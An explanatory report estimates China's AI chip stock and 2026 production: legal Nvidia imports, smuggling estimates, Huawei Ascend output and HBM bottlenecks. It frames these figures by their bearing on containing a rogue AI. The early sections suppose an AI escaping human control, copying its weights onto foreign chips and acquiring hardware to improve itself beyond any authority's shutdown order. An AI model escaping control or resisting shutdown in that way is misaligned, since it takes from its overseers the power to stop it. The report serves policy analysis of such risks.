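# China's AI computing power and what it means for containing a rogue AI

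## Why does it matter who governs a country's AI chips?

China's AI computing power is the country's stock of specialised chips for training and running AI models. About 10% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have supplied since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to *AI chips*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. Governments mostly treat China's share as a matter of trade and military strength, but it also matters for safety. If an AI system escaped human control and got onto chips in China, no American or European authority could order anyone there to switch it off.

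### Chips, weights and copies

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia sells the best-known ones. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design their own, and Huawei's line is called Ascend. The logic die, which does the calculations, sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data and send it to the die. When the memory can't supply data fast enough, the logic die sits idle. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022.

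An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and keeps adjusting the weights until the output improves. During inference, which comes afterwards, someone gives the finished model a prompt and the chips use the weights to compute an answer. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how governments could keep the option of halting AI development. The weights of the largest freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

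So a single copy of an AI could run in many places. An AI trying to improve itself would need far more hardware, for the same reasons AI companies do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* sorts the companies' computing into research, training and inference, and a self-improving AI would have a use for all three. Each extra copy working on the problem takes up chips for inference. Finding a better algorithm takes experiments, usually trial runs on smaller models, and more chips allow more of them. A successor with new weights then needs its own training run. It is uncertain how much of this an AI could skip. Barnett thinks that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, which would considerably reduce the hardware needed.

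A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any government. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international panel of experts, defines loss of control more narrowly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the report's definition, which requires that the systems be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI that has escaped onto a server whose owner can still shut it down is rogue but does not meet that definition. Whether people can regain control therefore depends largely on whether the server has an owner who is able and willing to shut it down.

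The usual ways of dealing with an adversary may not work against a rogue AI. Deterrence assumes an opponent that weighs threats and changes course to avoid them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. The obvious remaining option is to target the hardware it runs on.

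### The case for controlling chips

Compute governance means steering or limiting AI by controlling who may obtain, run and rent AI chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They start by arguing that the other ingredients of AI are hard to control, because anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained weights almost for free, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. But a chip is a physical object, and while one user is using it, another cannot.

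Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. By the paper's estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage or networking, and it needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. Regulators can count chips and look up their speed and memory, which they cannot do with research talent. Very few firms make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's chips are the exception, since American export controls pushed the company into a separate manufacturing chain. The paper compares an AI chip to a centrifuge for enriching uranium, because both are scarce, specialised machines used at a step that inspectors can watch. It estimates that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of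 all chips produced in 2022, so rules for them could leave almost all other computing unaffected.

The most useful property of chips for containing a rogue AI is what Sastry and colleagues call excludability. Anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent time on it from its owner, who can always cut the network cable or the power. They acknowledge that hackers may get in, but say the owner can easily expel them after detecting the intrusion. Cutting off access does seem easy, but detecting the intrusion is harder. The same paper notes that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running inside it, and that learning this takes the owner's cooperation.

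### Where the case is weak

Chips matter less if AI needs fewer of them. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling, by between threefold and sixtyfold a year according to estimates collected by Barnett. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the low rate, or three at the high rate, to finish in the same time. The range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even the low rate is fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around a limit on training. A developer can distil a large model into a smaller one, fine-tune an existing model for typically less than 1% of the original training computation, or let a model compute for longer before it answers.

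Sastry and colleagues reply that although greater efficiency lets developers match older models with fewer chips, the developers with the most chips will still build the best models, and those few developers remain easy to find. This should reassure a regulator worried about the most capable models. It helps less if a fixed level of ability is dangerous in itself, because small operators will eventually reach that level. They accept this, and suggest using the time before then to build defences.

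Older and weaker chips matter too. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip design typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, and chips stay in wide use long after newer ones replace them at the frontier. Someone who cannot get the best chips can combine a larger number of weaker ones, perhaps even gaming hardware, with some loss of performance. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, which makes each site smaller and harder to spot. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out, however, that such methods change how developers can use their chips without reducing how many they need.

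Chips are harder to track after they are sold than while they are being made. A government can follow new production by watching a handful of plants, but following sold chips means tracing buyers, resellers and scrapped servers, and smuggled chips may have no paper trail. Barnett considers the spread of hardware nearly irreversible once it has gone far enough, though he adds that large data centres still hold the great majority of AI computing power. Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting China off from AI chips, as the United States began to do in 2022, would strengthen the incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, which Washington would have less control over.

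These objections all concern making dangerous models. The original case for chip controls was mainly about that too, and it came with the caveat that one copy of a model runs on so little hardware that it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running it. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to catch every copy of an escaped AI, but they might keep it small by denying it the thousands of chips it would need to multiply, experiment and train a successor.

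### Who can give the order

If an AI escapes, investigators have to find the machines it runs on, for instance from the internet addresses it uses, and then get those machines turned off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Barnett co-wrote, describes a hopeful case in which the AI has spread only to a limited number of data centres that are easy to locate and shut down. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could shut down an AI that has spread across personal computers.

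The basic argument for an off switch, set out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), depends on people being able to spot the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Whether they can reach a component depends partly on engineering and partly on law. Sastry and colleagues model incident response on the way authorities deal with illegal online drug markets, where the people behind a site often stay anonymous and the practical step is to have the host take down its servers. That works where the authorities have power over the host. American officials can compel a cloud provider in Virginia, but an order to disconnect Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia would have to come from its operator or the Chinese state.

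The Chinese state may well be able to give that order quickly, perhaps faster than Washington could at home. But somebody has to notice the AI, tell the right people in Beijing and be believed, and Beijing has to agree that stopping it is worth the losses it would cause.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Whether China's AI computing is separate from the rest of the world's depends on what "separate" means, which could be at least three things.

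- **Separate law.** Chinese authorities, and not foreign ones, can compel the operator of a data centre to open its records or cut off a customer.
- **Separate hardware and software.** Programs use Nvidia's chips through a software layer named CUDA and Huawei's Ascend chips through another named CANN. A program written for one does not simply run on the other.
- **Separate networks.** Traffic from outside cannot readily reach the machines, because a filter blocks it or because no connection exists.

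A data centre can be separate in its legal jurisdiction, its hardware or its network connections without being separate in all three. A Chinese data centre may run American chips and serve users abroad, which would make it separate only in law. A military site might hold the same American chips but have no outside connection. A cluster of Ascend chips in a third country would be foreign-made but still answerable to local courts.

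Law determines who can switch a machine off, while hardware, software and networks affect how easily a program from elsewhere can get onto the machine and do anything useful there. Separation in law alone makes an escaped AI hard to contain, because the AI could get in much as it would anywhere else, but a foreign government that spotted it would have no power to remove it.

### Counting unlike chips

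A stock that mixes Nvidia and Huawei chips of several generations needs a common unit. The one most analysts of the subject borrow is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as follows:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Epoch AI chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, reaches 1 petaflop (a million billion operations a second) in eight-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format that AI developers now use widely for both training and inference. Epoch AI rates that at roughly half an H100, so a thousand Ascend 950s count as about 500 H100 equivalents (H100e).

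The measure comes from specification sheets and ignores memory, the speed of the links between chips, the kind of work and the quality of the software. Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, comes in two versions with the same logic die and therefore the same score, but the 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second to and from its memory and the 950PR only 1.6. A language model has to read its weights from memory over and over to generate an answer, so the 950DT is much better for that job. Its memory is about as fast as an H100's, so counting it as half an H100 understates its performance on work limited by memory speed. But Huawei's CANN software is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100e figure implies.

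The gap between the measure and real work can also change over time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A sales count in H100e can include chips that are not yet running, because Epoch AI counts a chip once it is delivered and ready to install, even if the data centre meant for it has no power yet.

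## How much AI computing power is in China, and where did it come from?

At the end of 2025, China had about 1.8 million H100e of AI computing power. This figure is based on *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count every AI chip that had reached the country. About half of the computing power came from Chinese chip companies, and roughly a quarter each came from legal imports and smuggling.

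| Origin of the chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | Simulations based on reported cases |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and sales estimates |
| Total in the country | 1.8 million | 1.1 to 3.0 million | Sum of the above |

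The low end of the total is the sum of the three low estimates, and the high end is the sum of the three high ones. ChinaTalk seems to have combined its own ranges the same way. The total would reach either end only if all three estimates were far off in the same direction, so the real range is probably narrower. Even so, ChinaTalk claims to be confident only of the order of magnitude.

ChinaTalk's headline figure is higher, at 2.8 million H100e, because it includes about a million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, made an independent estimate based on the computing that China's AI models need for training and use, and reached nearly the same number. This makes the total more credible, but his method doesn't separate chips inside China from those rented abroad, so it does little to confirm the figure of 1.8 million inside China.

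### Legal imports, chip by chip

Each time the US government restricted sales of a chip to China, Nvidia designed another that stayed within the new limits, and Chinese companies bought that one until the next rule restricted it too.

| Nvidia chip | Sold to China | Number bought | H100e | Rule that ended the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | First controls on advanced chips, October 2022 |
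| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | Tighter controls, October 2023 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | Tighter controls, October 2023 |
| H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | Licence requirement, April 2025 |

The US export rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined fast computation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. ChinaTalk considers both barely worse than the originals and blames the design of the controls. A year later, the US government revised the rules and closed this gap. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the revision was meant to stop companies from selling chips engineered to fall just below the thresholds, and also restricted sales to the overseas operations of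 companies headquartered in China.

The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, had very fast memory but only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, Nvidia's top chip at the time. H20s make up about three-quarters of China's legally imported AI chips and slightly less than half of those chips' total H100e. Because H100e ignores memory, it understates how much AI these chips can run. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better at inference than an H100, even though it counts as less than a sixth of an H100e.

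The United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, but China restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume.

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, adds only about 22,000 H100e. ChinaTalk found no sign that AI chips designed by Google or Amazon had reached China, since those companies mostly keep them for their own data centres. Intel's AI chips had no confirmed Chinese buyers.

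Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's AI computing power. Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, and the A800, H800 and H20 were made for the Chinese market, so counting them doesn't require guessing China's share of worldwide sales. The A100 was sold globally, so its figure is less certain and accounts for most of the uncertainty in the legal total.

### Chips from Chinese companies

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the computing power that came from Chinese chip companies. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's sales data, counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. A 910B is equivalent to about a third of an H100 and a 910C to about three-quarters, so together they come to about 701,000 H100e.

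The rest is spread over many firms. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, more than a third of Huawei's number, but they are so much weaker that they count as only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon follows with 44,000 H100e, Hygon with 27,000 and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 26,000. Five smaller companies (Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren) add about 37,000 in total. Some of these figures stop in mid-2025, and ChinaTalk left out a few makers that publish no specifications, so this part of the count may be slightly low.

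Several of the companies plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses should make the sales figures more certain. Performance is harder to establish, and ChinaTalk shares Epoch AI's doubts about the specification sheets. Developers' preferences suggest that Chinese chips are at least harder to use for training. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that Chinese companies still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. Chinese chips may therefore do much less than half of the training, although they make up half of the stock measured in H100e.

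### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling have to start from the cases that became public. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses those cases to give a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk adopted that estimate and counted each chip as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would bother only with the best chips, which in 2024 were mostly the H100 and H200.

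For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the total 200,000 times, each time picking a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range. The median was 312,000 H100e, and 90% of the totals fell between 176,000 and 565,000. The estimate had risen from 240,000 because of a single case, in which American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

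Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published the same month, gives a higher estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is comparable to all the computing power that the American AI company xAI had at the time. Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways, one using evidence of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China and the other using evidence of their resale inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree because a smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

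**Diversion.** Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which together cover about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. The smallest case is a college student with six A100s. Two cases make up nine-tenths of the computing power:

- Prosecutors say that Supermicro employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, though other passages imply at least half of the total.
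- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be worth about 111,000 H100e. Whether they went to China is unproven. Reuters reports that authorities have investigated the company for more than two years, and in November 2026 the United States put it on a trade blacklist.

Epoch AI discounts the alleged quantities before scaling them up. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes the reporting overall is about 80% accurate. With the midpoints of those ranges, these discounts reduce the 282,000 H100e to about 150,000.

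The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate, the share of all diversion that journalists or prosecutors have found. Epoch AI's median is 25%, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). Dividing 150,000 by the median rate gives a total of about 600,000. A rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give about 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies all the inputs, has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

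Little direct evidence supports the 25%. Epoch AI borrowed it from research on financial crime, where estimated detection rates are around 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than many illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier deals. That seems reasonable, but it's an analogy that evidence from the chip trade hasn't confirmed.

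**Resale.** Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Epoch AI estimated the total by multiplying a plausible number of dealers by a plausible volume for each, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger volumes between April and July 2025, when the H20 was restricted. The Financial Times estimated that over $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in that period, with one reseller reportedly selling about $400 million worth.

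Some buyers arrange their own smuggling instead of using the resale market, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of the chips pass through dealers and scales its result up to include the rest. The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined estimate gives more weight to diversion, where the evidence includes indictments with specific quantities. Its median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging random draws from two such distributions pushes the median up.

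Epoch AI's total exceeds ChinaTalk's by almost half because it assumes about 23% more chips and about 19% more computing power per chip. The second difference comes largely from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s. Epoch AI thinks that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available model on the grey market, and the Supermicro indictment describes diversions of it from April 2025. Epoch AI's mix of chips is therefore probably more accurate. The number of chips remains very uncertain, and each median lies well inside the other estimate's interval.

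If Epoch AI's figure replaces ChinaTalk's, the stock in the country becomes:

460,000 + 660,000 + 904,000 ≈ 2.0 million H100e

At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on estimates of smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap if sellers hid the destination when the servers left Malaysia and buyers had no reason to hide the origin when they reached China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e. Some of those chips may already be counted in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases,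 so the full amount can't be added to that list's total. But the gap suggests that this one route carried more than most of the known cases combined, which makes the lowest estimates of smuggling look unlikely.

### The official Chinese figure

China's National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, put what the government calls intelligent computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). ChinaTalk's count does not use this figure, so the two can be compared.

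A number in petaflops means little without the precision of the arithmetic, since most AI chips run 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Chinese-language coverage supplies it: 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, a dispatch by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the total as 1.59 million petaflops in FP16, a 16-bit format. An H100 reaches 0.99 petaflops in that format, so the conversion is:

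1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The official total is about 12% below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million and 20% below the 2.0 million that follows from Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, but above the 1.36 million that remains without smuggled chips. It could include some of the smuggled chips, or it could leave them all out and include more domestic chips than ChinaTalk found.

The match is closer than the quality of the official data warrants. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu 2025) gives the industry ministry's figure for the end of June 2025 as 788 exaflops, double the official total six months earlier. If both figures are in 16-bit arithmetic, China would have had to install about 810,000 H100e in half a year, nearly as much as ChinaTalk credits to Chinese chip companies over their whole history. More likely, officials began to count more facilities or changed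 the precision. The agency's previous annual report, 国家数据局's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), had used a different precision, giving national computing power as 280 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic.

Private forecasters did not expect the jump either. In February 2025, 谷 (2025) reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had predicted 1,037 exaflops for 2025. The industry ministry's newer total is 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). That would be about 1.9 million H100e if the ministry also used 16-bit arithmetic.

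The Chinese state does not directly monitor all of this computing power. In December 2025 its national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops and assign work to 96,000, according to 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. The monitored amount is a little over half of the official year-end total, so the rest of that total presumably comes from surveys and operators' reports.

### China's share of the world total

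Epoch AI estimates each country's share of global AI computing power from customs records, and adds domestic production for China. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that this method works because almost all advanced AI chips outside China's own supply chain are packaged in Taiwan. Packaging joins the processor to its memory, and the finished chips then leave Taiwan with customs papers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the United States 72% and China about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, in a result dated 27 October 2026. Epoch AI updated the underlying database on 12 November.

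China's share is larger by number of chips, about 18%, because its chips are weaker on average. ChinaTalk's figures are consistent with this: the roughly 2 million legally imported chips and 2.4 million Chinese ones average about 0.3 of an H100.

The American share has been rising. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's yearly figures, it was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China's stock can therefore grow quickly without its share of the world total growing.

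ChinaTalk's count is consistent with the 10% figure. Epoch AI had estimated the computing power of all leading AI chips sold at about 20 million H100e, so 1.8 million is 9% of the total and 2.0 million is 10%. But the count is only partly independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk took its import and Huawei figures from Epoch AI's sales data.

NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* gives a higher share, 14% to 15%, which it attributes to Epoch AI's analysis of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips working together as one system). A list of known clusters is a poor basis for national shares because countries differ in how much they disclose. Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese entries as a lower bound, since they cover only verified systems. Chip shipments give a fuller picture, but coverage still varies by dataset. For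 example, the ownership estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* exclude smuggled chips.

### What the counts cannot see

ChinaTalk counts chips that reached China, including any that have since burned out. The oldest A100s were more than five years old by the end of 2025, and no public source shows how many still work. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them and whether many of them are usable in large clusters.

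Working chips may also sit idle. 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study by a Chinese state research institute, found wide differences in how heavily AI computing centres are used, and singled out those that local governments and state-owned investors had built. It gives no national rate of use. Idle chips still belong in an estimate of how much hardware is physically there for someone to use, though they matter little for most economic purposes.

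The count leaves out other chips that are close to China. American officials approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) stresses that approval is not delivery. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so that stockpile alone would add a third to ChinaTalk's total.

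Military holdings are the least visible. A count based on sales includes chips that the armed forces bought from ordinary suppliers but doesn't list them separately, and the official total may omit military sites. Knowing who bought the chips also isn't enough to establish who uses them. The American government lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, but both also run large commercial cloud services, and the same data centre could serve military or commercial customers.

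## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Chinese companies will probably make about 1.1 million H100e of AI chips in 2026, which would increase China's stock by about 60%. The 1.1 million figure combines Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei with its assumption that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power Chinese chipmakers produce. Huawei needs no American licence to sell its chips in China, but many of them contain foreign memory, and the Chinese factories that make them rely partly on foreign tools.

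### From silicon wafer to finished chip

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into separate dies. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two large logic dies and 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant mounts the logic dies and the HBM on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them.

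Many of the logic dies came from Taiwan. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers in 2024, using the company Sophgo as a front. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected this supply to run out by mid-2026.

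Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older kind and exposes the same layer several times to print finer lines than one pass allows. This is slower and more expensive, and each extra pass adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

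Defects are a bigger problem for large dies than for small ones. If they are spread evenly over the wafer, the share of dies that work (the yield) falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the 137 mm² dies for a phone chip work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The same formula gives a yield of about 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure roughly 665 mm², and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. The 70% is an assumption, so these aren't SMIC's real yields, but the drop in yield as dies get larger shows why Huawei would want smaller ones when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC.

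Even so, SMIC can probably make enough logic dies. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that it would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre and finer chips by the end of 2026, and calculated that less than 10% of its capacity would yield more than a million Ascend dies. They thought Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for them.

SMIC makes chips slowly, however. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC. New capacity at SMIC therefore takes most of a year to show up in sales.

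### Why memory became the bottleneck

HBM is difficult to make because the manufacturer has to thin memory dies, stack them and connect them vertically. The three main suppliers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced restrictions on HBM exports to China, with full compliance due on 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks. They estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in total, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung.

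Epoch AI works out how much of this was left for 2026:

- Huawei received about 80% of the 13 million stacks. At 16 gigabytes each, that is 166 million gigabytes.
- By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Packaging ruins about a fifth of the chips, so these took about 122 million gigabytes.
- The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs, after the same packaging losses.

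It then adds 150,000 chips, for a 2026 total of 430,000, because Huawei probably also used smuggled memory in 2025 and so drew less on the stockpile. The smuggling figure is speculative. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, and assumed a price of $15 a gigabyte. Patel and colleagues allege that the two companies got HBM into China by attaching it to chips that did not work, but believed that this particular trade had stopped by September 2025.

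Huawei designed the two versions of the Ascend 950 around the shortage. The 950PR is mainly for prefill, the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory, so slow memory slows it down less. The 950DT has faster memory and is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer.

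The 950PR's memory moves data at half the speed of the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks it is similar to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM and which China's largest memory maker, CXMT, already makes in large quantities. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* describes the 950PR's memory as HBM. Epoch AI's explanation seems more likely. In a purported photograph of the chip that Epoch AI cites, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei was also mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM.

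### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up how many chips each source of memory could supply. Multiplying those numbers by each chip's H100e gives the computing power:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.77 | 331,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 121,000 |
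| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 871,000 |

The sum is within about 1% of Epoch AI's published 880,000, and rounding probably explains the difference. By the same method, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful, so their total computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, it would still be 6%.

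The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful. After CXMT's quarterly report of 30 October, Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's most advanced HBM reportedly worked, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and even limited production was not due until the end of 2026. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since 2024 but has not confirmed any output. If none of these 240,000 chips appears in 2026, Huawei's total falls to about 750,000 H100e.

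The figure for the 950PR is also uncertain, because it is Huawei's reported production target. Sales so far are compatible with that target. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, report an estimate by the market research firm IDC that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips of all types in the first half of 2026. Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 more in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year. That would be a steep increase, but Tom's Hardware reported in May that full-scale shipments of the 950PR would begin only in the second half.

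### Why counts of chips mislead

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's production would fall in 2026, from 805,000 chips to at most 300,000. That looks far too low next to Epoch AI's 1.5 million, and the difference comes from chips that don't use Chinese HBM. The two forecasts largely agree about Chinese HBM itself. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while Epoch AI expects enough for 240,000 950DTs. But Patel and colleagues thought the stockpile of foreign HBM would be gone by the end of 2025, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, though Huawei then planned half its production around it.

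Huawei's output also grows more slowly in computing power than in number of chips. Patel and colleagues count 805,000 chips in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and the rest were mostly 910Bs, each worth about a third of an H100e. Together they equal roughly 550,000 H100e. An increase to 880,000 H100e is a rise of 60%, while the number of chips rises by almost 90%. Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips also rises by 60%, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

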